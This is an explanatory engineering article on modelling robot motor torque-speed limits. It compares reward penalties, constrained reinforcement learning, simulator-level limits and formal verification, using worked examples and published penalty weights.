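# Actuator limits as reward penalties or as hard limits in the world model

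## Motor limits and the places they can be written down

An actuator is the motor, gearbox and drive electronics that move one joint of a robot. Its speed and torque (turning force, measured in newton-metres, N·m) are limited, and the faster the joint is turning, the less torque the motor can produce. These limits always apply to a real robot, but they apply in a simulator only if someone has written them in. Many robot controllers now learn their movements in simulators, where falls do no damage. A controller trained with an impossibly strong motor can end up relying on torque that the real robot does not have.

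Many engineers penalize torque, energy or abrupt commands in the controller's reward, the score that training tries to raise. Others cap violations of the motor's limits and train the controller to stay under the cap, or write the limits into the simulated physics, so that an impossible command produces only the motion a real motor could produce. The choice may hardly matter at gentle speeds, but it matters a good deal when the robot works near its limits. It also matters when somebody wants a mathematical proof that a movement is safe, because the proof covers only the motor in the model.

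### The motor equation and the operating region

An electric motor turns current into torque. While it spins it also works as a generator, and the voltage it generates, the back-electromotive force or back-EMF, opposes the supply and grows in proportion to speed. Northwestern University's *Brushed DC Motor Theory*, a teaching page for engineering students, gives the balance of voltages at the motor's terminals:

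V = i·R + L·(di/dt) + kₑ·ω

Here V is the applied voltage, i the current, R the resistance of the windings, L their inductance (which matters only while the current is changing), ω the speed in radians per second and kₑ the back-EMF constant. Once the current has settled, the middle term vanishes, and the applied voltage equals current times resistance plus back-EMF. Torque is proportional to current, τ = kₜ·i, where kₜ is the torque constant. Replacing i gives the torque that a voltage V can sustain at speed ω:

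τ = kₜ·(V − kₑ·ω) / R

On a graph of torque against speed, this is a straight line. It starts at the stall torque, kₜ·V/R, where the motor stands still and the whole supply voltage drives current. It falls to zero at the no-load speed, V/kₑ, where the back-EMF cancels the supply voltage.

In SI units, kₜ and kₑ are equal because energy is conserved. The electrical power input, i·V, becomes either heat, i²·R, or mechanical power, τ·ω. Substituting τ = kₜ·i and dividing by i gives V = i·R + kₜ·ω, which is the voltage equation with kₜ in place of kₑ. A motor that produces more torque per ampere therefore also generates more opposing voltage at a given speed, so its top speed is lower at a given supply voltage.

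Taken alone, the torque-speed line allows far too much torque at low speed. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so a motor can take a large current only briefly. The iron core also saturates at high current, so each extra ampere adds less torque than the one before. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, therefore add a peak torque, set where the real torque curve deviates by 20 percent from one proportional to current. They describe this peak as a recommended limit to keep the windings from burning out, not an absolute one.

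The operating region is the set of speed and torque pairs that respect both the voltage line and the peak torque. The torque-speed limit is the edge of this region, the largest torque the actuator can deliver at each speed. For a motor driving a load, the limit is flat up to a corner speed and then slopes down to zero. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a robot to walk and jump in low gravity, uses this shape, with a "cutoff" speed at the corner and the no-load speed where the limit reaches zero.

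A gearbox sits between the motor and the joint. Electric motors tend to produce high speed and low torque, with speeds up to 10,000 revolutions per minute according to Northwestern University's *8.9. Actuation, Gearing, and Friction*, while robots need low speed and high torque. An ideal gearbox with ratio G divides the speed by G and multiplies the torque by G, which leaves the power unchanged. A real gearbox loses some torque to friction and the impact of gear teeth.

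### One motor, worked through

As a made-up example, a motor runs on a 48 V supply and has a winding resistance of 0.3 ohm, a torque constant of 0.1 N·m/A, a back-EMF constant of 0.1 V·s/rad, a peak torque of 4 N·m and a lossless 10:1 gearbox. The voltage is ordinary. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) models the hip motor of a legged robot at the same voltage, with the same two boundaries.

At standstill the supply could drive 160 A through the windings, which would produce 16 N·m of torque and 7,680 W of heat. The peak torque limit of 4 N·m holds the current to 40 A and the heat to 480 W. The gearbox raises the 4 N·m to 40 N·m at the joint. The full 40 N·m is available up to a motor speed of 360 rad/s, or 36 rad/s at the joint, where the back-EMF leaves only 12 V, just enough to push 40 A through 0.3 ohm. Above that speed, the available torque falls quickly.

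| Joint speed (rad/s) | Back-EMF (V) | Voltage left to drive current (V) | Largest usable current (A) | Joint torque the motor can deliver (N·m) | Joint torque under one fixed cap (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 36 | 36 | 12 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 42 | 42 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last column describes a simulator that limits only the peak torque, so it still allows 40 N·m at 42 rad/s. To produce that torque, the real motor would need 12 V to drive the current and 42 V to overcome the back-EMF, a total of 54 V, but the supply provides only 48 V. The motor therefore delivers half the torque and half the power, 840 W instead of 1,680 W.

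Motor limits are often written as constants. URDF, a widely used file format for describing robots to simulators, gives each joint one torque limit and one speed limit, which together form a rectangle, as Shin and colleagues point out. No rectangle fits the motor in the worked example. One that extends to 48 rad/s at 40 N·m includes combinations of speed and torque the motor cannot reach, and one that stops at 36 rad/s excludes higher speeds the motor can reach with less torque. *OmniXtreme* (2026), on highly dynamic humanoid motion, reports that standard torque clipping ignores speed-dependent limits, and that this is a major source of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the machine. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also drops fixed bounds and computes each limit from the maximum current, the supply voltage and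 the torque constant.

Physics engines can represent the slope with little computation. NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope*, a specification for the PhysX engine, uses two inequalities, one that lowers the torque ceiling as speed rises and one that lowers the speed ceiling as torque rises. The slope of the speed ceiling is calculated from datasheet values as R/kₜ² divided by the square of the gear ratio. For the worked motor, the slope is 0.3 rad/s per N·m, so the joint speed may not exceed 48 − 0.3·τ, which again gives 36 rad/s at 40 N·m and 42 rad/s at 20 N·m. The specification also multiplies the supply voltage by about 0.9, because drive electronics usually cannot deliver all of it to the motor. Near the no-load speed, small errors in voltage cause large errors in torque. With the 0.9 factor, the joint's top speed falls to 43.2 rad/s, and its available torque at 42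 rad/s falls from 20 N·m to 4 N·m.

By the same equation, the motor can produce more torque at a given speed when braking than when driving, because the back-EMF helps to drive the current. To brake with 40 N·m at 42 rad/s, the worked motor needs 42 V minus 12 V, or 30 V, which is well within the supply. The full peak torque is therefore available, and on paper it stays available up to 60 rad/s. The braking current flows back to the battery, so Shin and colleagues, whose 45 kg four-legged robot KAIST Hound brakes its legs this way at every stride, left room for it by charging the battery to 81 V instead of its full 84 V. NVIDIA's two inequalities use absolute values, which give braking the same limit as driving and so understate the available braking torque.

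These limits all describe steady-state behavior. *Physical AI* (2026) lists heat build-up, friction and control delay as further things a simulation should include, and NVIDIA says its envelope leaves out temperature and fast transients. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) finds that at high speed even the sloping line allows somewhat too much torque.

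### One joint as a learning problem

Suppose the actuator in the example swings a light link of a robot arm towards a wall. The state is everything needed to predict what comes next, here the joint's angle and speed. The action is the command at each time step, here a torque. On many walking robots the action is instead a target angle, which a spring-like controller converts to torque. The transition rule gives the next state from the current state and the action. Over each step, the speed changes by the torque times the step length, divided by the inertia, and the angle changes by the speed times the step length.

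The torque-speed limit enters the world model in the transition rule. If a link has an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², turns at 42 rad/s and receives a command of 40 N·m, a transition rule with a fixed torque cap predicts a speed of 42.4 rad/s one millisecond later. The real joint reaches about 42.2 rad/s because the motor can't produce the full 40 N·m at that speed.

A world model describes how states follow from actions, and a physics simulator is one kind. An unlimited model is a world model that carries out commands the real actuator could not, because its limit is missing or too loose. A simulator with a fixed 40 N·m cap is therefore an unlimited model of this joint at driving speeds above 36 rad/s, but a good model at lower driving speeds.

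The reward is a number that scores each step, for instance higher the closer the arm is to its target. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into commands. A plan is a fixed sequence of commands that doesn't react to what happens along the way. The optimiser is the procedure that searches for the policy or plan with the highest total reward. In reinforcement learning, it runs the policy many times, usually in simulation, and adjusts the network to favour the commands that scored well.

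Lee (2026), in the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, combines these parts in a small example of a mobile robot that drives up to a docking station. The state is the remaining distance and the speed, and the action is an acceleration between a fixed minimum and maximum. The reward subtracts weighted squares of the distance, the speed and the acceleration command. Acceleration is therefore both limited and penalized. The limits rule out commands outside the range, while the penalty lowers the reward for large commands within it.

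### The same joint as something to prove

A specification is a property that a system should satisfy, such as "the arm stops before the wall". *Closing the Loop* (2026), on checking neural-network controllers, uses two kinds. A reach property requires every trajectory to enter a goal set, and an avoid property requires every trajectory to stay out of the unsafe states at each step. Both properties cover every trajectory, whereas each simulation run in testing covers only one starting state.

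A verifier is a procedure that proves or refutes that a policy or plan meets its specification in a given world model. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such tool works. The user combines the policy and the transition rule into a single function from the current state to the next, and specifies a region of states to cover. The tool computes guaranteed bounds on the quantity of interest over that region. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the region into smaller pieces and recomputes them. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". In the paper's planning example, the tool searches over commands between −5 and 5 at every step, whatever the state, so the limit is again a fixed cap. For a real motor, the user would have to put the slope into the transition rule or the constraints by hand.

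*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building high-assurance guarantees for AI systems out of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It defines the guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model", and asks that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

### Five places for the limit

An engineer who knows the motor's operating region can write it down in any of five places, and each changes something different:

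- A penalty in the reward changes which behaviour scores best, and leaves the simulated joint as strong as it was.
- A constraint on learning changes which policies training aims for, by holding a measured violation, such as the share of steps with too much torque, under a set budget.
- A limit in the transition rule changes what a command does, because the simulated joint receives only the torque the motor could deliver at that speed.
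- A limit in the specification changes what the verifier has to prove, because a plan that asks for undeliverable torque now counts as a failure.
- A clamp on the running machine changes the command itself, in the onboard software or the drive, just before it reaches the motor.

Penalties come in a few standard kinds. A torque penalty penalizes the squared torque of every joint at every step, however small. An energy penalty applies to mechanical power, which is torque times speed, so it is zero for a joint that holds a heavy load without moving, even as the motor heats up. An action-rate penalty penalizes the squared change from one command to the next, which discourages jerky control. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) uses all three, each with its own weight, and adds a torque-limit penalty that applies only to the part of the torque above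 a soft threshold.

On the worked joint, these penalties match the real limit poorly. A torque penalty is the same for 40 N·m at 10 rad/s, which the motor can deliver, as for 40 N·m at 42 rad/s, which it cannot. A torque-limit penalty with a fixed threshold also treats the two cases alike. An energy penalty is higher at the higher speed, 1,680 W against 400 W, but it would also penalize 1,440 W for 40 N·m at 36 rad/s, which is feasible.

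Engineers often write limits in several of the five places at once. *Push the Limit* (2026), on humanoid sprinting, sets an effort limit for each simulated joint and also penalizes the policy for energy use, abrupt commands and torque near the limit. *ZEST* (2026) combines the clamp with the transition rule. To train Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to do continuous backflips, it copies the limiting algorithm of the robot's power system into the simulator, so that the policy trains under the restrictions it will meet on the robot.

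Proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for training robots, includes a step called clipping, which removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update. The term can be confused with limiting motor commands. Lee warns that this step does not bound the commands, and that the policy's output range or the controller must do so.

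## The case for penalties in the reward

An engineer starting on a new robot often has a file of its dimensions but little data on its motors. *Towards bridging the gap*, from ETH Zurich, prints question marks in place of the gear ratio, motor constant and winding resistance of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, because its authors are not allowed to disclose them. Those three numbers fix the slope of the torque-speed line. A reward penalty doesn't need them, because it uses torque, joint speed and the policy's commands, which the simulator already has at every step. Penalties can also discourage vibration, guide learning and save energy, which a torque limit doesn't do by itself.

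### The usual penalties and their weights

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, print the rewards for seven legged robots. The reward at each step is a weighted sum. Its main positive term pays its full weight when the robot moves at the commanded velocity, and falls off exponentially as the squared error grows. Three of the negative terms are the standard penalties, summed over the joints j:

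- Torque: w·Σ τⱼ²
- Joint acceleration: w·Σ αⱼ², where α is the rate at which the joint's speed changes
- Action rate: w·Σ (aⱼ − aⱼ′)², where a is the policy's current output, here a target angle, and a′ is its previous one

Arora and Ratha (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head*, add a power penalty, w·Σ |τⱼ·ωⱼ|, to the reward for Unitree's Go2, a small four-legged robot. Because of the absolute value, braking a joint is penalized as much as driving it at the same power.

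The table gives the weights as penalties. The A1 and Go1 are small four-legged Unitree robots, and the H1 and G1 are Unitree humanoids.

| Robot and source | Reward for perfect speed tracking | Torque | Joint acceleration | Action rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal B and D, Sabatini and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.00001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | none |
| A1, Go1 and Go2, Sabatini and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.0002 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | none |
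| H1, Sabatini and colleagues | 1.0 | none | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | none |
| G1, Sabatini and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ (legs only) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | none |
| Go2, Arora and Ratha | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Sprinting humanoid, *Push the Limit* | 5.0 | 0.01 (only near the limit) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.005 (on power squared) |

With the torque penalty weight used for the small robots, 40 N·m on one joint gives a penalty of 0.32 points per step, a fifth of the reward for perfect speed tracking. With ANYmal's weight, the penalty is 0.016. A smaller weight makes sense for a heavier robot, which needs more torque just to stand, but the G1's torque weight is 67 times smaller than ANYmal's even though the G1 is lighter, at about 35 kg. These weights come from tuning, and nobody could work them out from a motor's datasheet.

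The sprinting humanoid is the most demanding case in the table. It is 1.8 m tall, its leg motors peak at 330 N·m, and a lightened version ran 100 m in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. Its reward penalizes torque above 90 percent of each joint's limit, rather than all torque, and adds a further penalty above 80 percent at the hip pitch joint, which swings the leg forward and back. It also penalizes joint speed above 90 percent of the limit, with a much larger weight of 5. The published table gives no units for power. If the unit were watts, a joint working at 1,000 W would reduce the reward by 5,000 per step, so the code presumably rescales the power first.

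The penalties are useful even though the simulator already has an effort limit, because that limit caps only torque and power can still rise with speed. *Push the Limit* states that the robot needs an energy penalty to keep joint power within the motors' capacity. This penalty partly replaces a full torque-speed limit.

### What a torque limit leaves open

Suppose the commands to the joint from the previous section's example alternate between +30 and −30 N·m at every step. Both commands are inside its 40 N·m limit, so a limit in the dynamics doesn't change them, and the joint shakes. A torque penalty doesn't help much either, since it charges 900 units per step whether the torque alternates or stays at 30 N·m. An action-rate penalty does discourage the shaking. The command changes by 60 N·m at every step, which gives a penalty of 3,600 units, while a steady 30 N·m gives none.

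Arora and Ratha trained a policy for the Go2 with 14 penalties of the usual kinds, then added a new one. A second output of the policy network predicts the joint torques from the robot's state, and the reward falls with the squared difference between the predicted and actual torques. Jerky, irregular torques are hard to predict, so they lower the reward more. On the real robot, over two runs of 10,000 steps each, the typical rate of change of torque fell from 124.3 to 96.0 N·m/s.

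The paper's summary also gives a 16.8 percent fall in mean torque and a 12.8 percent fall in mechanical power, but these figures come from different versions of the method. The version with the lowest torque cut mechanical power by 7.4 percent, and the version with the lowest power cut torque by 10.1 percent. The share of steps on which torque and its rate of change both stayed within safety thresholds rose from 88.9 percent to a little over 94 percent. This is a real improvement, but more than one step in twenty still fell outside the thresholds.

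Penalties also help the policy learn. If the simulated joint limits torque to 40 N·m, then commands of 50 and 80 N·m produce the same motion and the same reward, so training does not favor 50 over 80. A penalty on the commanded torque gives 50 the higher reward. The penalty has to apply to the command because the clipped torque is 40 N·m in both cases.

### Energy as a real objective

A robot that can walk a route in two ways, both well within its motors' limits, should usually take the one that drains the battery less. A hard limit can't enforce that preference because it allows both. The idea of putting energy in the reward is several years old. Arora and Ratha cite a 2021 paper by Fu and colleagues, *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, for the observation that a learned policy may settle on bounding at low speeds, even though trotting takes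 less energy. More recent work has tried to estimate energy use more accurately.

The ETH Zurich group built its energy term from the physics of the motor. It adds three quantities:

- Heat in the windings, which is τ²·R/(G·k)² for each joint, with R the winding resistance, G the gear ratio and k the motor constant
- Mechanical power, τ·ω, with a partial credit for braking where the robot can recover some of the energy
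- The power that goes into lifting the robot's body and legs

For the joint in the worked example, the heat is 0.3·τ², which a penalty on mechanical power alone leaves out. A squared torque penalty is the heat term with a made-up constant, and it is accurate only if every joint has the same constant. On Tytan, another of the group's four-legged robots, the hips have a fixed gear ratio, but the knee's ratio varies between 0.8 and 9 as the leg bends, so the same knee torque produces about 127 times as much heat at one end of the range as at the other. A single torque weight for all joints would badly misrepresent the knee's heat.

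The rest of the reward has only three terms, for velocity tracking, collisions and the speed at which the feet hit the ground. The designers divide the energy term by one plus the square of the commanded speed, because losses grow roughly with that square and a fixed weight would penalize fast running most heavily. They also phase it in during training, with a half-life of typically 500 iterations, because large penalties early on can stop the robot from finding a gait at all.

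On a running track, ANYmal D had a cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 1.27, 32 percent lower than the 1.86 of an earlier controller. But the earlier figure comes from ANYmal C, an older model, on a day 16 °C warmer. The group also credits its more accurate simulator, which let the robot walk with straighter knees. The new reward probably helped, though the experiment can't show how much.

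An accurate energy formula does not include the motor's limits. The joint in the worked example can't deliver 40 N·m at 42 rad/s, but the formula still gives 480 W of heat and 1,680 W of mechanical power for that point. ANYmal had a similar problem with its battery. A running policy from the same fitted simulator reached about 4 m/s in simulation and about 3 m/s on the robot, where the battery's 32 A current limit capped its speed. The group lists voltage and current limits as future work.

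A formula can also miss energy that the robot uses. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) measured the current leaving the battery of a Unitree Go1 50 times per second. They trained a neural network to predict that current from joint torques and speeds, and used the prediction as a penalty in simulation. They tested the six best new policies on the robot, added the measurements to the data, and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting policy with a formula for mechanical power plus winding heat, and gave this version the same 24 hardware tests.

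The table shows the reduction in power relative to the starting policy, after subtracting what the robot uses with its motors idle.

| Speed (m/s) | Penalty from the formula | Penalty from measured current |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.8 | 6.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.0% | 24.2% |

The team carefully compared the old and new policies by alternating them on the same robot every 80 seconds, so battery state and temperature affected both. Measured power is the better target where a lab can collect it, but it requires repeated hardware tests. The team also had to limit how much the policy could change in each round, because training might otherwise exploit errors in the predicted current.

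Other groups use a crude penalty even when they have a good model. Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a detailed power model to the left arm of a Unitree G1 intended for apple picking. The model covers mechanical power, winding heat, two kinds of friction and interactions between moving joints, with a typical error of about 1 W. They use it only to evaluate the policy. For the reward, they chose a squared torque penalty, with a weight of 0.00005, because it is smooth and quick to compute.

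The torque penalty only roughly tracks energy use. In the fitted model, two of the three wrist joints have no winding loss and friction dominates, so the penalty discourages torque that uses little energy and ignores speed, which uses more. On the real robot, the arm used an average of 71.5 J per reach over 30 reaches, with a standard deviation of 48.3 J.

In that project the penalty was also nearly the only thing that limited the torque during training. The simulator is an unlimited model: the simulated arm can go from rest to its top speed of 2.5 rad/s within one 10-millisecond step, and the simulator calculates afterwards what torque that would have taken. Holding 10 N·m on one joint for a whole three-second reach reduces the reward by 1.5 points, while a successful reach adds 700. A penalty that small can help the policy choose between two good reaches, but it is unlikely to make the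 policy give up a reach because the torque is too high.

### One weight, three tasks

A small example shows what happens when a penalty has to stand in for a limit. Suppose each N·m of torque u earns b points of task reward, and the reward also contains a squared torque penalty with weight λ. The optimiser maximises

b·u − λ·u²

Suppose the reward subtracts a penalty of λu² for torque u, and each extra N·m adds b to the task reward. One more N·m also adds about 2λu to the penalty, so the total reward is highest where the two are equal, at u = b/(2λ). With λ = 0.05, the best torque is 10b N·m. If the motor's limit is 40 N·m, the best torque stays within it as long as b is at most 4.

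On an easy task, with b = 1, the optimiser picks 10 N·m and leaves three quarters of the motor's 40 N·m limit unused. With b = 4 it picks exactly 40 N·m. On a hard task, with b = 8, it picks 80 N·m. In a model without a torque limit, that command earns 640 points for the task and loses 320 to the penalty, for a total of 320, while 40 N·m would total only 240. The real motor delivers at most 40 N·m, so the task reward is 320 instead of the simulated 640.

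Raising the weight to 0.1 brings the hard task down to 40 N·m, but it also cuts the middle task to 20 N·m and the easy one to 5 N·m. For any weight λ, a task with b above 2λ·40 exceeds the limit. A higher weight can prevent this for any given b, but no single weight fits every task. The problem gets worse with speed. At 42 rad/s the worked joint can deliver only 20 N·m, so the first weight, which fitted the middle task exactly, now leads to twice the available torque on that task.

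Whether 10 N·m is too little torque on the easy task depends on the purpose of λ. If λ represents the value of battery charge, 10 N·m is the right torque, because any more would add more penalty than task reward. If someone chose λ only to keep the robot under 40 N·m, the robot is moving more weakly than it needs to. Often a single λ is used for both purposes, which makes it hard to tell which one it is poorly set for.

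### Charging only beyond the limit

A better stand-in for a limit charges nothing up to 40 N·m and a fixed amount, μ, for each N·m beyond it:

b·u − μ·max(0, u − 40)

Each extra N·m of torque adds b to the score, and each N·m beyond the 40 N·m limit also subtracts μ. If μ is larger than b, the best torque is exactly 40 N·m, and raising μ further doesn't change it. If μ is smaller than b, the score keeps rising with torque up to the maximum the model allows.

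| Gain per N·m, b | Squared penalty, λ = 0.05 | Squared penalty, λ = 0.1 | Charge of 10 per N·m beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 N·m | 5 N·m | 40 N·m |
| 4 | 40 N·m | 20 N·m | 40 N·m |
| 8 | 80 N·m | 40 N·m | 40 N·m |
| 12 | 120 N·m | 60 N·m | no upper bound |

The exact-penalty result in optimisation theory generalises this. For well-behaved problems, a penalty proportional to the violation gives the same solution as a hard constraint once its weight exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the amount by which the best score would improve if the limit were one unit looser. In the example, the threshold is b. Adding an energy penalty lowers it, because high torque is already discouraged. With λ = 0.05, one more N·m at the limit adds 4 points to the energy penalty, so the weight on the violation only has to exceed b − 4.

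This works because the penalty has a sharp corner at 40 N·m. Squaring the excess gives a smoother signal but barely penalizes small violations, so the best torque is always somewhat over the limit. With b = 8, it is 44 N·m at a weight of 1 and 40.4 N·m at a weight of 10. Sabatini and colleagues use the sharp form for joint angles, with a penalty proportional to how far the joint has gone past a soft limit. The soft limit lies inside the hard one, which leaves some room for error.

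However, the engineer now has to know the limit. For a real motor, the 40 in the formula must become a function of speed, and writing that function takes the same motor data as writing the limit into the simulator, so the penalty no longer has the advantage of needing no data.

### Why nobody knows the right weight in advance

The remaining difficulty is that a real reward doesn't contain a b. The value of one more N·m at a given moment depends on everything the robot does afterwards. It may be close to zero during gentle walking, but in a stumble it may be the difference between recovering and falling. Sabatini and colleagues subtract 200 points when their humanoids fall. If exceeding the limit by 40 N·m for ten steps would prevent a fall, a penalty of 0.01 per N·m per step would subtract only 4 points, so breaking the limit would give the higher reward. The penalty would have to exceed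 0.5 per N·m per step to reverse that. The value of extra torque also changes with the commanded speed, the terrain and every other weight in the reward.

For the sprinting humanoid, the reward gained by using high torque exceeded the penalty for it. At its highest speed on hardware, its hip and knee pitch joints reach about 99 percent of their torque limits, well into the range where the penalties apply. When the team relaxed the limits in simulation, the robot could run faster. So the simulated effort limit, rather than the penalties, kept the torque down at top speed.

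A very high weight can make the policy use much less torque than the limit allows. During training, the policy's commands include random noise so that it can discover better ones. Suppose the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 5 N·m. The optimiser then chooses an average command at which the chance of exceeding the limit equals b/μ. With b = 4 and μ = 10, the average is 38.7 N·m, close to the limit. With μ = 400, the chance has to be 1 percent, and the average falls to 28.4 N·m, so the policy gives up more than a quarter of the available torque to avoid penalties caused by noise. With b = 8 and μ = 10, the average is 44.2 N·m, above the limit, although the same penalty enforced the limit exactly without noise.

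Engineers find weights by trial and often have to repeat the search. Nai and colleagues tried three weights in every round because the best weight changed as their power model improved, so fixed settings worked poorly from one round to the next. Arora and Ratha say their new penalty needs retuning whenever the randomised conditions in the simulator change. The ETH Zurich group's division by commanded speed is also a manual adjustment of the weight, made for one known cause. In constrained learning, the training algorithm raises or lowers the weight according to how much violation it measures.

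## The case for constraints on the learned policy

An engineer can justify a joint limit of 40 N·m with a datasheet or a heat test, but has no such source for a penalty weight of 0.0002. In constrained learning, the engineer sets the 40 N·m limit directly, along with how much violation to tolerate, and the training algorithm works out how heavily to penalize violations. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained controllers for seven different legged robots this way and read the torque and speed limits automatically from each robot's URDF file.

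### The budget and the multiplier

The standard formulation, called a constrained Markov decision process, adds a cost to the reward. At every step the simulator returns a reward R and a cost C, and training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·Rₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·Cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs, d is the budget, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose C is 1 on any step that exceeds the torque limit and 0 otherwise. If a policy exceeds the limit on 2.5 percent of steps, the discounted total of C averages 0.025/(1 − γ), which is 2.5 for γ = 0.99.

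The choice of cost function matters because a constraint on average torque can let individual steps exceed the joint's limit. Suppose half the steps come from the easy task in the previous section (b = 1) and half from the hard one (b = 8), the energy penalty is 0.05·u², and the constraint holds the average torque to 40 N·m. The best policy uses 5 N·m on the easy task and 75 N·m on the hard one. This averages 40 N·m, but the torque on the hard task is nearly twice the joint's limit. Kim and colleagues use averages for quantities like foot slip, but for torque, speed and joint angle they count the steps outside the allowed range.

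Many algorithms solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight m that changes during training:

L = J(π) − m·(J_C(π) − d), with m ≥ 0

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current m and updating m to max(0, m + η·(J_C − d)), where η is a step size. The multiplier m rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget, but never below zero.

On the hard task alone, with the limit of 40 N·m as the constraint, the score is 8u − 0.05u² − m·(u − 40), and the best torque is 80 − 10m. With η = 0.05, training goes like this:

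| Round | Multiplier m | Torque (N·m) | Excess over the limit (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 42.5 | 2.5 |

The multiplier approaches 4, the reward gained per extra N·m at the limit. On the easy task it stays at zero, because the best torque, 10 N·m, is already within the limit. On a task with b = 12 it rises to 8. The engineer sets the same 40 N·m limit each time and doesn't have to guess how heavily to penalize torque.

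The step size still needs care. With η = 0.2, the multiplier jumps from 0 to 8, the torque drops from 80 N·m to zero, the multiplier falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Kim and colleagues avoided multiplier methods partly because they are sensitive to their settings and often train unstably.

### The argument against fixed weights

The general case for constraints comes from outside robotics. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty weight is usually the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable.

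Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. For each task in the previous section, some weight on squared torque brought the best torque to 40 N·m. Suppose instead that each extra N·m adds more to the score than the last, as it might for a jump that only works at full power, and that the score is 0.1·u² for a torque u of up to 80 N·m. With a penalty of c per N·m, the optimal torque is 80 N·m when c is below 8 and zero when c is above 8. It is never 40 N·m, the best torque within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a small problem built from a sine and a cosine, where every weight leads either to a violation or to needless caution.

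Even where a good weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one paper, a small image classifier had to work with at most half of its connections active, and the search for a weight took seven full runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier of 400 points had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of the fixed weights tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, gave 70 percent. A multiplier updated during training reached it for 15 of 20 step sizes, nearly always settling at about 1.83. The grid of fixed weights jumped from 1 to 2.15, and the paper acknowledges that a finer search might well have found a weight that works. The experiment does support the paper's claim that a usable step size is easier to find than a usable weight.

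Advocates of constraints also worry about accountability. A team that lowers a torque penalty to make its robot faster can call it tuning, but if it raises a hard torque limit from 40 to 45 N·m, anyone can compare the new limit with the datasheet.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty is the more natural choice for a preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold, and that a moderately tuned penalty often gives adequate results. They also accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve. The plain multiplier method fails on their own sine-and-cosine example, so they needed a damped update, which adds another setting to tune. A policy can also meet a constraint in training and break it on new data, though they point out that penalties have the same weakness.

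They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the violation. The previous section's penalty on torque beyond the limit is one of these, and the jump example shows why it deserves the exemption. A torque of 40 N·m scores 160 and a torque of 80 N·m scores 640, so a penalty above 12 per N·m of excess makes 40 N·m the best choice. The argument is therefore much stronger against the usual squared torque penalty than against a penalty with a corner at the limit, though the latter still needs a large enough weight.

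Where the set of allowed values has a simple structure, they also recommend enforcing the requirement directly before introducing any multiplier, for instance by projecting each value back into range. A motor's torque range at a given speed is a simple set, a single interval, so their advice arguably favours clipping for this limit.

### One coefficient for seven robots

Kim and colleagues used constraints to train controllers for robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, six of them four-legged and one the humanoid Atlas. Earlier controllers often needed ten or more reward terms. Kim and colleagues kept three, for following the commanded velocity, low torque and smooth commands, and replaced the rest with eleven constraints. The only reward coefficient they changed between robots was the one on torque, which still varied thirtyfold after they allowed for mass, from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small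 Mini-cheetah. They also adjusted some constraint limits, such as foot clearance, to each robot's size, but these are in metres and an engineer can choose them by looking at the robot.

A logarithmic barrier can replace the multiplier. For each constraint, it adds log(d − J_C)/t to the objective, which acts like a penalty weight of 1/(t·s) on the cost, where s = d − J_C is the unused budget. With t = 100, the weight is 0.005 when 2 units of the budget are unused and 1 when 0.01 units are unused. The constraint therefore has little effect on a policy far below its budget and a strong effect on one close to it.

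The logarithm is undefined for a policy that is over budget, and a new policy nearly always is. The algorithm therefore sets a temporary limit just above the policy's current cost and lowers it toward the budget as the cost falls. For example, a policy at five times the budget gets a limit of 5.02 times the budget.

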